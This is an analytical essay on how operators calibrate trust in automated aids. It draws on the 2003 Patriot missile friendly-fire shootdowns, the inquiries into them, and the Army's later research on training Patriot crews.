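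The rule is even less useful when threats are rare. "Reliability" means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert. By that measure, an aid that never gave an alert would have been 99.98% reliable in Iraq. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with software that predicts air traffic conflicts. Its reliability was above 65% if they counted every case where it correctly gave no alert, and below 65% if they counted none of them.

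An aid with low reliability can also be useful if it provides information that the person lacks. A person who weighed that information perfectly would never do worse for having it, but real users can do worse because checking a poor aid takes attention and its wrong answers can mislead them. The value of an air-defense aid therefore depends on what else the crew must do and how easily they can check an alert.

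### Matching trust to the machine

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is different from reliance, which they use broadly to mean any dependence on the automation. An officer may trust the software but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and use it anyway because there are too many targets.

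Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add two further qualities:

- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An officer who feels about equally confident in software that is right 60% and 95% of the time has poor resolution.
- Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment. For Track 214, the imagined fighter with a broken transponder, an officer might trust the measured altitude but doubt the "hostile" label, and doubt it more on a night when several transponders have failed.

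Trust can rest on the automation's performance (its record), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why it was built). A crew that has never seen an error can base its trust only on a good record. A crew that understood the process would know that the software lowers the score of a friendly aircraft with a silent transponder. Understanding the purpose would also help, since the Defense Science Board described Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to heavy missile attacks, which are very different from a sky full of friendly aircraft.

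Recent work supports the link between trust and behavior. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between people's trust and how often they switched to an AI system's advice when they disagreed with it. Inappropriate reliance was more common when trust was very high or very low. But *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that many studies only ask people how much they trust a system overall. High trust may be justified if the system performs well, so researchers also have to measure its performance.

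### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested people on a task closer to air defense. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds, and some features were hidden. They could change their answer after receiving advice, sometimes wrong, from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

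The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. Both groups changed most often when the advice came from an algorithm described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, perhaps because of their military education and training with AI.

The raw switching rates are weak evidence for this. Cadets had been right in 77% of practice trials and civilians in 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice more often. The rates also combine changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. None of the participants had to watch a radar display for hours or fire a weapon.

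### What improves calibration

Graded alerts show how likely a threat is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which six students completed roughly 8,000 trials. Four-level alerts helped more than ordinary ones only when the students' other task was difficult. In a 2017 radar simulation by Fletcher and colleagues, people looked for possible enemy submarines. Graded alerts changed where they looked and how readily they judged something to be a threat (their criterion), but did not improve their ability to tell threats from non-threats (their sensitivity). Such alerts may help a busy crew decide what to check first, but they do not seem to make people better at telling friend from enemy.

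People may use an automated aid poorly even when it shows its confidence. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants worked with a fairly sensitive aid (d′ = 3) that estimated its certainty with each answer. They used it so little that they combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people do.

Telling people how often alerts are true has better support. In a 2009 experiment by Wang and colleagues, students used a combat identification aid that was always right when it identified a friend. Its "unknown" response could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral. Participants who knew how often the aid's identifications were correct relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. But Bagheri and Jamieson found no improvement when they told people an aid's hit and correct-rejection rates. This may be because, under Bayes' rule, people cannot work out how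 often an alert is true from those rates unless they also know how common threats are.

Plain counts may make this easier to understand. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test had a disease. The physicians succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts. An air-defense instructor could say that 9 of 50 alerts will be true. In Schuler's own experiments, where participants did two tasks at once, this kind of information made them adjust only slightly faster.

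Another common proposal is to explain the aid's reasoning. The rationale, as set out in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), is that people who understand why an aid gives its advice can better predict when it will fail. But according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output themselves.

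People also learn from experience with failures, but slowly. In two studies by Hutchinson and colleagues, participants classified vessels with an aid whose reliability could change. Their acceptance of its advice fell more after reliability dropped than it rose after reliability improved. In the later study, participants used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust.

If training matched the software's true error rate, an air-defense crew would have to work through thousands of tracks to see one mistake. Instructors therefore have to make failures artificially common, and they should tell the crew they are doing so, or the crew may learn to distrust the software too much.

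### No errors for years, then several in one night

A crew's experience is a poor guide to such rare errors. Suppose a crew watches 1,000 friendly flights a year in peacetime, and the software mislabels one flight in 1,000 at random. The crew has a 37% chance of going a year without seeing an error. Yet in a war like that of 2003, only 18% of alerts from the same software would be true. If the software mislabels one flight in 10,000, the crew has a 61% chance of seeing no errors in five years.

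In the 2003 war, coalition aircraft flew an average of about 1,370 sorties a day, more than this crew would watch in a year. No single battery would see them all, but the force would encounter errors that most crews had never seen. If these errors were independent and happened once in 10,000 sorties, the force would expect about four during the war. The chance of two or more on any one day would be less than 1%.

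Several errors in one night therefore suggest a shared cause, such as a wrongly entered safe-passage corridor, a transponder fault in a group of aircraft, or a software flaw triggered by a certain flight path. If such a cause raised the error rate to one in 200 on a night with 1,370 sorties, the software would produce about seven false labels.

Repeated alerts that share a cause are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two batteries running the same software may mislabel the same aircraft for the same reason, so the second alert adds little evidence. To account for this, a crew would have to lower its trust in the alerts within hours, possibly before being told that the earlier ones were false.

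## 2003: The Patriot friendly-fire incidents and the official reviews

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and an American pilot fired on another battery whose radar had locked on to his jet. Patriot's assigned role was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but according to the Defense Science Board they had no assigned role against aircraft. The batteries fired on the two aircraft anyway because they had classified both as missiles.

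### The Tornado

On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and launched a missile in self-defense. It hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both airmen.

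The main public account of the Tornado shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. The board found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and that their battery had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which would have made another attack seem more likely.

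The Tornado was much like Track 214, the hypothetical fighter with a broken transponder, except that the software classified it as a missile. The IFF challenge was a weaker check on that classification than it seemed, because the software already treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile, and a second missing reply added little information.

Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. These codes might not have helped, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

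The crew also had little chance of getting a second opinion. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio relay through a nearby battery. They had no data link to show them what other units knew about the aircraft.

### The F-16

On March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the US Central Command account in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board wrote that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site.

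According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to check the identification or stop a launch. Public accounts do not describe what the display showed or how long the radar tracked the aircraft.

Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that several other pilots in similar encounters had maneuvered sharply and called radar planes for help getting a Patriot battery to break its lock.

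### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The battery reported the track to its battalion's control center, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading toward it.

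The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to Central Command's summary of its investigation, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). This crew received a second opinion, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had lacked, but it was wrong. Because the batteries used the same type of radar and software, their agreement added little evidence.

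Riggs (2004) gives the most detailed account of the crew's screen in *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation. Riggs had been embedded with the battery that fired, but left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for what happened. They said the screen showed a ballistic missile symbol with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The crew could have opened a display of the track's speed, which might have shown that it was too slow for a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

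It is unclear whether anyone gave a separate order to fire. Central Command's summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, describes an order to bring the battery to "launch status", followed by the launch of two missiles. It says soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but gives no details. Riggs's sources said that readying the launchers set off an automated launch sequence. If they were right, the last human decision was to ready the launchers, and the software then fired the missiles.

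No public review gives the crew's decision time in seconds. As a rough guide, a Patriot crew had about 90 seconds to detect and engage an Iraqi FROG-7, a short-range missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. White's father told reporters that White saw the launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they hit in less than 10 seconds.

Riggs also describes two cases in which crews held their fire. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen relabeled the second F/A-18 in White's flight from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and chose to examine the flight data first. The next day, the battery that had shot down White displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system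 and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

### What the reviews blamed

Central Command and the British board both found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement, but they explained the accident differently. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

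The British board counted the transponder as one of several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered many types worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also blamed the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, and return routes that did not account for the Patriot batteries' locations.

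The board's explanation is more useful for preventing another accident. A better cockpit warning would help a pilot whose transponder has failed, but a battery using the same broad criteria could still mistake another aircraft with no transponder signal for a missile.

The board also cited training as a cause. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing generic threats but not false alarms. The Army's lessons-learned center reached a related conclusion in a briefing it prepared after the invasion, according to Government Executive. Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

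The same briefing recommended running the systems manually and making every effort to avoid batteries operating alone. It also recommended relying more on procedures such as safe areas for friendly aircraft, because electronic identification had worked poorly in earlier exercises. In some of those exercises, so many units challenged the aircraft that the aircraft's transponders overloaded.

Douglas (2003), in *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an information paper from the Army's air defense school, listed two further problems: soldiers knew little about the settings entered into Patriot before a battle or how these affected the fighting, and Patriot units did not tell each other about anomalies. According to Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army did not warn the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

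The Army's formal boards of inquiry also criticized training. In classified reports quoted by Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the boards objected to "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army Research Laboratory later traced the crews' trust in the software to design and training decisions made over many years.

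### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance throughout the war and published a summary in January 2005. It called the missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But it identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents.

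The first problem was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". Exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. The second was the lack of a shared picture of the air battle. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes could not reliably exchange data or match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

The board's third criticism was that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation did not suit a war in which about 60 fire units faced nine missiles and some 41,000 friendly sorties. The Army had trained operators to trust the system.

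The board recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors and giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions. It expected this to require new software, displays and training. An unclassified extract from the full report, which Hawley quotes, also called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

Giving crews more control over launches would not have been enough by itself to prevent the shootdowns. A crew that believes a missile is about to hit them will probably approve the launch unless they can quickly check whether the system has classified the target correctly. The British board wrote that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, although slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004) suggest that Patriot was in automatic mode for the shootdowns.

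Stricter rules of engagement could help when there is no time for such a test. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that a battery that cannot tell aircraft from missiles needs much more restrictive rules. However, a crew under such rules might hold fire against a real missile.

### Failures above the battery

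In an MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) looked for causes of the Tornado shootdown at every level of command. McCarthy used the engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety limits. The analyst asks what each part of the organization should have prevented, what it knew, and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

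The battery had no data link because a shipment was delayed, but someone chose to let it operate without the link to protect nearby troops. McCarthy argues that the battalion could still have passed on narrower missile criteria by voice. Higher headquarters had air and land liaison officers, yet the return routes were not coordinated with the positions of the batteries. The British had checked only one IFF mode on the ground, and nobody told the Tornado's crew in flight that their transponder was silent.

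McCarthy's thesis shows how several organizations could each rely on a safeguard that another had failed to maintain. The Tornado's crew trusted their transponder to identify them, and the Patriot crew expected any friendly aircraft to answer their identification signal. But McCarthy worked mainly from the public British and American summaries, so the thesis could not establish why commanders made the choices they did.

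### Postol and the false missile tracks

Other critics thought the reviews paid too little attention to the equipment. Riggs had repeatedly seen false missile tracks on Patriot screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the battalion's operations center shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

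The most detailed technical explanation came from the MIT professor Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. If a second Patriot radar is operating nearby, its pulses also bounce off the aircraft, and the first radar may mistake one of these echoes for its own. Suppose the stray echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the real one. The first radar then calculates an extra distance of

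(300,000 km per second × 0.0001 seconds) ÷ 2 = 15 km.

The radar shows a "ghost" about 15 km beyond the aircraft in the same direction. Because the radar points upward, the ghost also appears higher than the aircraft. Postol calculated that for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

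In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Postol added that the interceptors must also have been at fault. A missile fired at a ghost should search only a limited area around it, but two of the interceptors had changed course substantially to reach the real aircraft.

Some evidence supports Postol. The Army command in charge of Patriot during the war reported that electronic signals had interfered with each other and that this could have contributed to the loss of an American fighter. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, said the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together.

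A false track is not needed to explain the Tornado shootdown, because the aircraft's actual flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A false track is a more plausible explanation for the F/A-18 shootdown, although Riggs's sources said the aircraft's symbol did not resemble the false tracks they had seen before. Postol's title calls the theory a guess, and it seems more convincing as an explanation of the false tracks than as the main explanation for both shootdowns.

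Riggs's sources thought the speed display would have helped the crew distinguish White's aircraft from a missile. But if the crew was looking at a ghost, the display might have shown a missile's speed. In that case, more time at the console would have helped little without information from another kind of sensor.

### What remains secret

The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, as are the Army boards' reports that Hawley quotes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary of the F/A-18 incident, and the summary does not explain how a radar or crew could mistake the aircraft for a faster missile. The public therefore cannot check how Patriot's software identified the aircraft as a missile or how often it made the same error.

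Some of the evidence may never have been recorded. According to Riggs, none of the data recorders in the battalion that shot down White were working. The Defense Science Board also wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the incidents.

### Two of 11, or two in 41,000

Hawley reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the same two shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties, or 0.005%.

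| Object | Patriot engaged it | Patriot did not engage it |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile threatening a defended area | 9 | 0 |
| Friendly sortie | 2 | about 40,998 |

The 18%, from the first column of numbers, is how often the target was friendly when Patriot fired. The 0.005%, from the bottom row, is how often Patriot shot down a friendly flight. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* emphasized the figure from the top row, nine successful intercepts out of nine.

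The 18% share of mistaken engagements depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been about 2%, but friendly pilots would have been no safer. The figure is also uncertain because it rests on only 11 engagements. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

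The rate per sortie understates the danger to pilots who flew near Patriot batteries, because it includes flights that never came within range. It also leaves out the F-16 and every false label that did not lead to a launch.

The top row is also selective. The Arms Control Association reports that Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles and that Patriot did not engage 14 of them. Of those 14, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for not engaging the other nine, though it implied that at least three had posed no threat.

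The 18% figure may understate how likely a "missile" label was to be wrong when a crew saw it, because it counts only the mistakes that ended in a launch and leaves out the false tracks that crews rejected. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks, some from before the invasion. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, only about 4% of the objects labeled as missiles would have been real.

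## 2004 to 2017: The Army's study of Patriot crews and their training

Partly because of the 18% figure, Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air defense school, asked for a study of the crews. The boards of inquiry had already worked out what happened on the nights of the shootdowns, and Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. In a 2004 email that Hawley quotes, Vane asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

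The Army Research Laboratory responded with the Patriot Vigilance project, which Hawley led. In the summer and fall of 2004, the team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate the system. They briefed Vane in October. The project was a case study, with no experiments, in which the team worked backward from the shootdowns to the decisions that had made them likely.

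### How the team explained the shootdowns

Hawley later described the team's explanation as a network of causes, starting with what the team called undisciplined automation, which resembles Parasuraman and Riley's "abuse". Patriot's designers gave little thought to which duties the automation left to the operators, whether people could perform them, or how to train for them. Each upgrade added some automation, so operators slowly became supervisors, and there was no single point at which the Army had to redesign their job.

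The Army also knew from a series of operational tests that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as better target recognition, but did not fully correct the problem. Crews did not learn about it from their training or written procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

Crews learned to trust the system. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged this trust, although Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft during the war. Afterward, he writes, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

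Crews drilled for air battles much as they drilled for setting up the equipment, by repeating a routine. Units tested them on the same routines, so crews and commanders took good scores as proof that the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery and battalion control stations.

The team argued that all this had made automation bias likely by the time the war began. An inexperienced crew that has never heard of false missile tracks has little reason to question a missile symbol on the screen. The team therefore concluded that the operators had done what the Army trained them to do, and put most of the blame on earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

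### A second look before firing

The team recommended that the Army rethink Patriot's automation and command arrangements so that soldiers, not the software, make the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews. The first recommendation requires more than human approval of each launch. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, define positive human control as a decision to shoot or hold fire based on conscious problem solving. A crew that approves whatever the software recommends would not meet this standard, even in semiautomatic mode.

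One change to the controls addressed a problem that contributed to the second shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that the software could not fire until someone had taken a second look. According to both Riggs's sources and Hawley's 2017 account, readying the launchers triggered the automatic launch at the F/A-18. Hawley adds that the battalion's tactical director, who gave the order, had meant only to prepare.

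In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley described the remedy, a new setting called Weapon Safe. It has the same effect as standby without the drawbacks, because an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. An order to prepare can no longer accidentally become an order to fire, but the setting gives the crew no new evidence about what the target is.

The Army added the fire coordination center to the battalion's command post to supply that evidence. The center was similar in concept to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, it would take over the firing decision from the existing battery and battalion shelters. A larger team with more information might recognize a friendly aircraft that two people in a van would miss, but only if it did so in time. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado incident at less than 10 seconds, while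 the British board put it at about one minute. A center that needed 20 seconds to compare reports could have helped only if the board's estimate is right.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place, and that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission.

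### The 2006 software test

The Army tried the fire coordination center during an operational test of new Patriot software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), which was supposed to correct many of the problems seen in 2003. The test ran from the summer of 2006 to early 2007, and Hawley's team evaluated the human factors.

The team became worried before the test started. The test unit spent most of a year preparing and completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required level of performance. In the test's mock air battles, crews again engaged friendly aircraft. The conditions that lead to such mistakes also recurred, including dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Hawley calls all of these "all-too-frequent" but gives no counts.

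The Pentagon's operational test office reached a similar conclusion about training in its fiscal year 2007 report, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. The office found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and that some operations required more expertise than training to the Army's standard provided. By 2011 the office's director, Michael Gilmore, had made the same criticism of the most recent Patriot test.

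The 2006 test was also less demanding than the 2003 war in some ways. The Army had only one simulator of the necessary type, so it could test just one battery at a time and could not use the simulator to recreate a case like the F/A-18 shootdown, in which several units reported the same false missile. The Army also had not yet followed the test office's recommendation that the simulators model IFF. Patriot did exchange data with other air defense systems much better than it had in 2002.

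The recurrence of errors fits the team's explanation, but it is not strong evidence for any one cause. Hawley points out that when crews arrive poorly trained, nobody can tell whether bad results come from the equipment or from the crews. The organizers made this even harder to tell by rewriting test events to work around the crews' weaknesses. The test also did not establish whether the fire coordination center improved firing decisions. In 2007 Hawley still listed the center among the changes to come.

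Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support the software's release on the promise that the Army would fix the problems later. The formal request for release mostly failed to address the problems with training and human performance.

### Why 20 years of assessments missed the problem

Near the end of the test, the Army official who represented Patriot's users asked how so many years of human factors work could have missed these problems. The Army had started a program called MANPRINT in the mid-1980s to make sure new equipment suited the soldiers who would use it. Hawley's team reviewed the program's Patriot assessments and related test reports.

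The early assessments dealt mostly with controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with users. These methods suited a system that people operated by hand, but the assessments changed little after the operators became supervisors. Questionnaires are a poor way to find the problems that came with this change, because users who do not understand a new function cannot report what they are missing.

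The assessments also left out well-known accidents and failures elsewhere that involved similar problems. These included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, and an air traffic control system on which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had spent more than $3.5 billion before safety concerns stopped it.

Some of the errors seen in 2003 had appeared in earlier tests. People usually dismissed them as isolated training issues that somebody could fix later, and in most cases nobody did. Hawley gives several organizational reasons:

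- MANPRINT divided its work into separate areas, such as equipment design, personnel and training. Supervisory control involved all of them, so it fell between them.
- Testers classified soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the system's performance.
- When a test revealed a hardware fault, the program manager had to submit a plan to fix it. When it revealed a training fault, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible for training, which did not have to reply.

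The last reason is especially convincing because it explains how a problem could persist even when everyone did their own job properly. In 2017 Hawley added that the Pentagon tends to finalize a system's requirements at the start and do most of the serious testing near the end, when it is too late to change much.

Hawley was criticizing his own professional community, which makes the review more credible. But he does not say how many assessments the team read or how often each kind of error appeared in them. The review is therefore more useful for explaining how the Army could overlook a problem than for judging how visible the problem was at the time.

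### Training crews to notice the exception

The team's main training proposal was deliberate practice, in which an expert coach watches trainees closely, tells them what they did wrong and why, and has them try again. Hawley and colleagues had seen many units use something closer to free play, where crews ran through simulated battles with little supervision or feedback.

The researchers also proposed judging crews on whole scenarios of known difficulty. Army manuals break a job into tasks and set a standard for each, which works for setting up a launcher, but a trainee could pass every separate task in an air battle and still not know how to fight one. Instructors would need a steady supply of scenarios, because trainees start to recognize one after about three uses.

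Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, turned these ideas into a guide for units. Crews first learn to handle ordinary situations reliably, then face scenarios that are ambiguous or contain the "unbriefed surprises" that the Defense Science Board had called for. This second stage aims to teach sensemaking, the ability to work out what a situation means and, in particular, to recognize when a routine response no longer fits.

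For example, an instructor could have the software label Track 214, the imaginary fighter with a broken transponder, as a ballistic missile heading for the battery. A trainee who opens the flight data sees that the object is too slow to be a missile and holds fire. The instructor then asks what prompted the check, so that the trainee learns when to check the flight data as well as where to find it. The next scenario should contain a different kind of error, so that trainees do not just memorize the mistakes of 2003.

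To write such scenarios, the Army would have to find out where the software fails and tell its crews. Hawley and colleagues wanted tests that push the system to its limits, so that operators could learn which situations call for less trust. They admitted that even well-prepared operators might not be able to adjust their trust this way.

They also left open whether soldiers should first learn on a less automated system. Gary Klein, who had developed the recognition-primed model, warned that software that filters information can keep beginners from seeing the patterns they need to learn. Bainbridge had raised a similar concern about operators who never run a plant by hand.

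Training in crew coordination could also help Patriot units when soldiers' frequent moves between posts break up crews. Hawley and Mares cite Army aviation research in which such training worked about as well as keeping the same people together.

### How long it takes to train an operator

The team thought the Army also gave its operators too little time to learn. Hawley and colleagues compared Patriot training in 2006 with training for two similar jobs.

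| Job | Time to qualify | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of weapon training, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months | 19 weeks of school, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with unit service, first as an enlisted operator |
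| FAA controller of aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

Israeli operators also had to pass regular practical exams, and anyone who failed automatically came off alert duty.

These figures show that other organizations thought such work needed more preparation. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for the Israeli crews or the controllers, so the figures can't be used to judge how much safer the extra time made the work. The 31 months also include general officer training and ordinary unit duties.

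To support their case for more training, the researchers cited the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's estimate that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years at about 50 hours a week, to become an entry-level expert. Others put the figure at 10,000 hours. Both are general estimates rather than measurements of air-defense crews, so they are weak evidence for how long a Patriot course should be. The crews' poor preparation for the 2006 test is stronger evidence that they needed more training.

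Hawley and Mares also questioned how much certification showed about a crew's ability. In one battalion's program, which they considered excellent in most respects, soldiers had to reach the entry-level standard for crews within 180 days of arrival and the most advanced standard within 270 days. Interviewees compared the Army's entry-level standard to a learner's permit. A certified crew could handle a normal air battle but might struggle when the situation was not what it appeared to be.

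### A trial, new simulators and slow reform

The team and the air defense school then tested the new training with soldiers from an operational Patriot battalion. Hawley and three colleagues describe the trial in *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (2007). The trial used stand-alone simulators, sample lessons, and experienced soldiers as instructors. The organizers wanted to show what the training would look like, how well it would work, and how soldiers would receive it.

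The 2011 article reports positive results on all three counts, but it gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. It is some evidence that the training was practical and that soldiers accepted it, but not that they got better at telling friendly aircraft from missiles.

After the trial, units could get the stand-alone simulators, but the Army did little to adopt deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important part. Hawley argues that decades of military research show that the design of training often matters more than the equipment. Frequent personnel changes also continued to break up crews before they became expert.

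*Simulator helps ADA students train for fight* (Sherman, 2012) describes a new Patriot simulator at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, that the Army described as a response to the lessons of 2003. The Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences (ARI) later developed the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a set of computer lessons for new control officers and assistants. The lessons teach how experts approach complex problems that have no clear solution, which is close to what Hawley and Mares meant by sensemaking.

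In 2019 Drzymala and colleagues identified six complex skills that Patriot crews need: crew resource management (making good use of everyone and everything available), decision-making, interpretation, situation awareness, system operation and vigilance. They proposed seven ways to improve training in these skills. The list suggests that Army researchers had come to see the job much as Hawley's team did, but it is not evidence that crews in the field had changed.

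Hawley's 2017 assessment was mixed. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Trainees practiced incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

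### "A de facto fully automated system"

After 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley wrote in 2017 that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may have the authority to stop a launch, but if they cannot recognize that the system has mislabeled a track, they will not use it.

In the earlier example, with an error rate of one in 1,000 sorties, the software raises 41 false missile alerts and nine true ones. A crew that accepts every alert fires at 50 objects, as the software would by itself, while a crew that rejects 80% of the false alerts and none of the true ones fires at about 17. Training is valuable insofar as it moves a crew from the first result toward the second, and the Patriot Vigilance project did not measure how far training can move one.

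The claim also covers only crews that trust the software too much. The day after the F/A-18 shootdown, the same battery's officers ignored 15 missile tracks because they no longer believed the system, not because they had become more skilled. If the tracks had been real, ignoring them could have been disastrous. A poorly trained crew can therefore either follow the system automatically or disregard it, depending on what the crew has just experienced.

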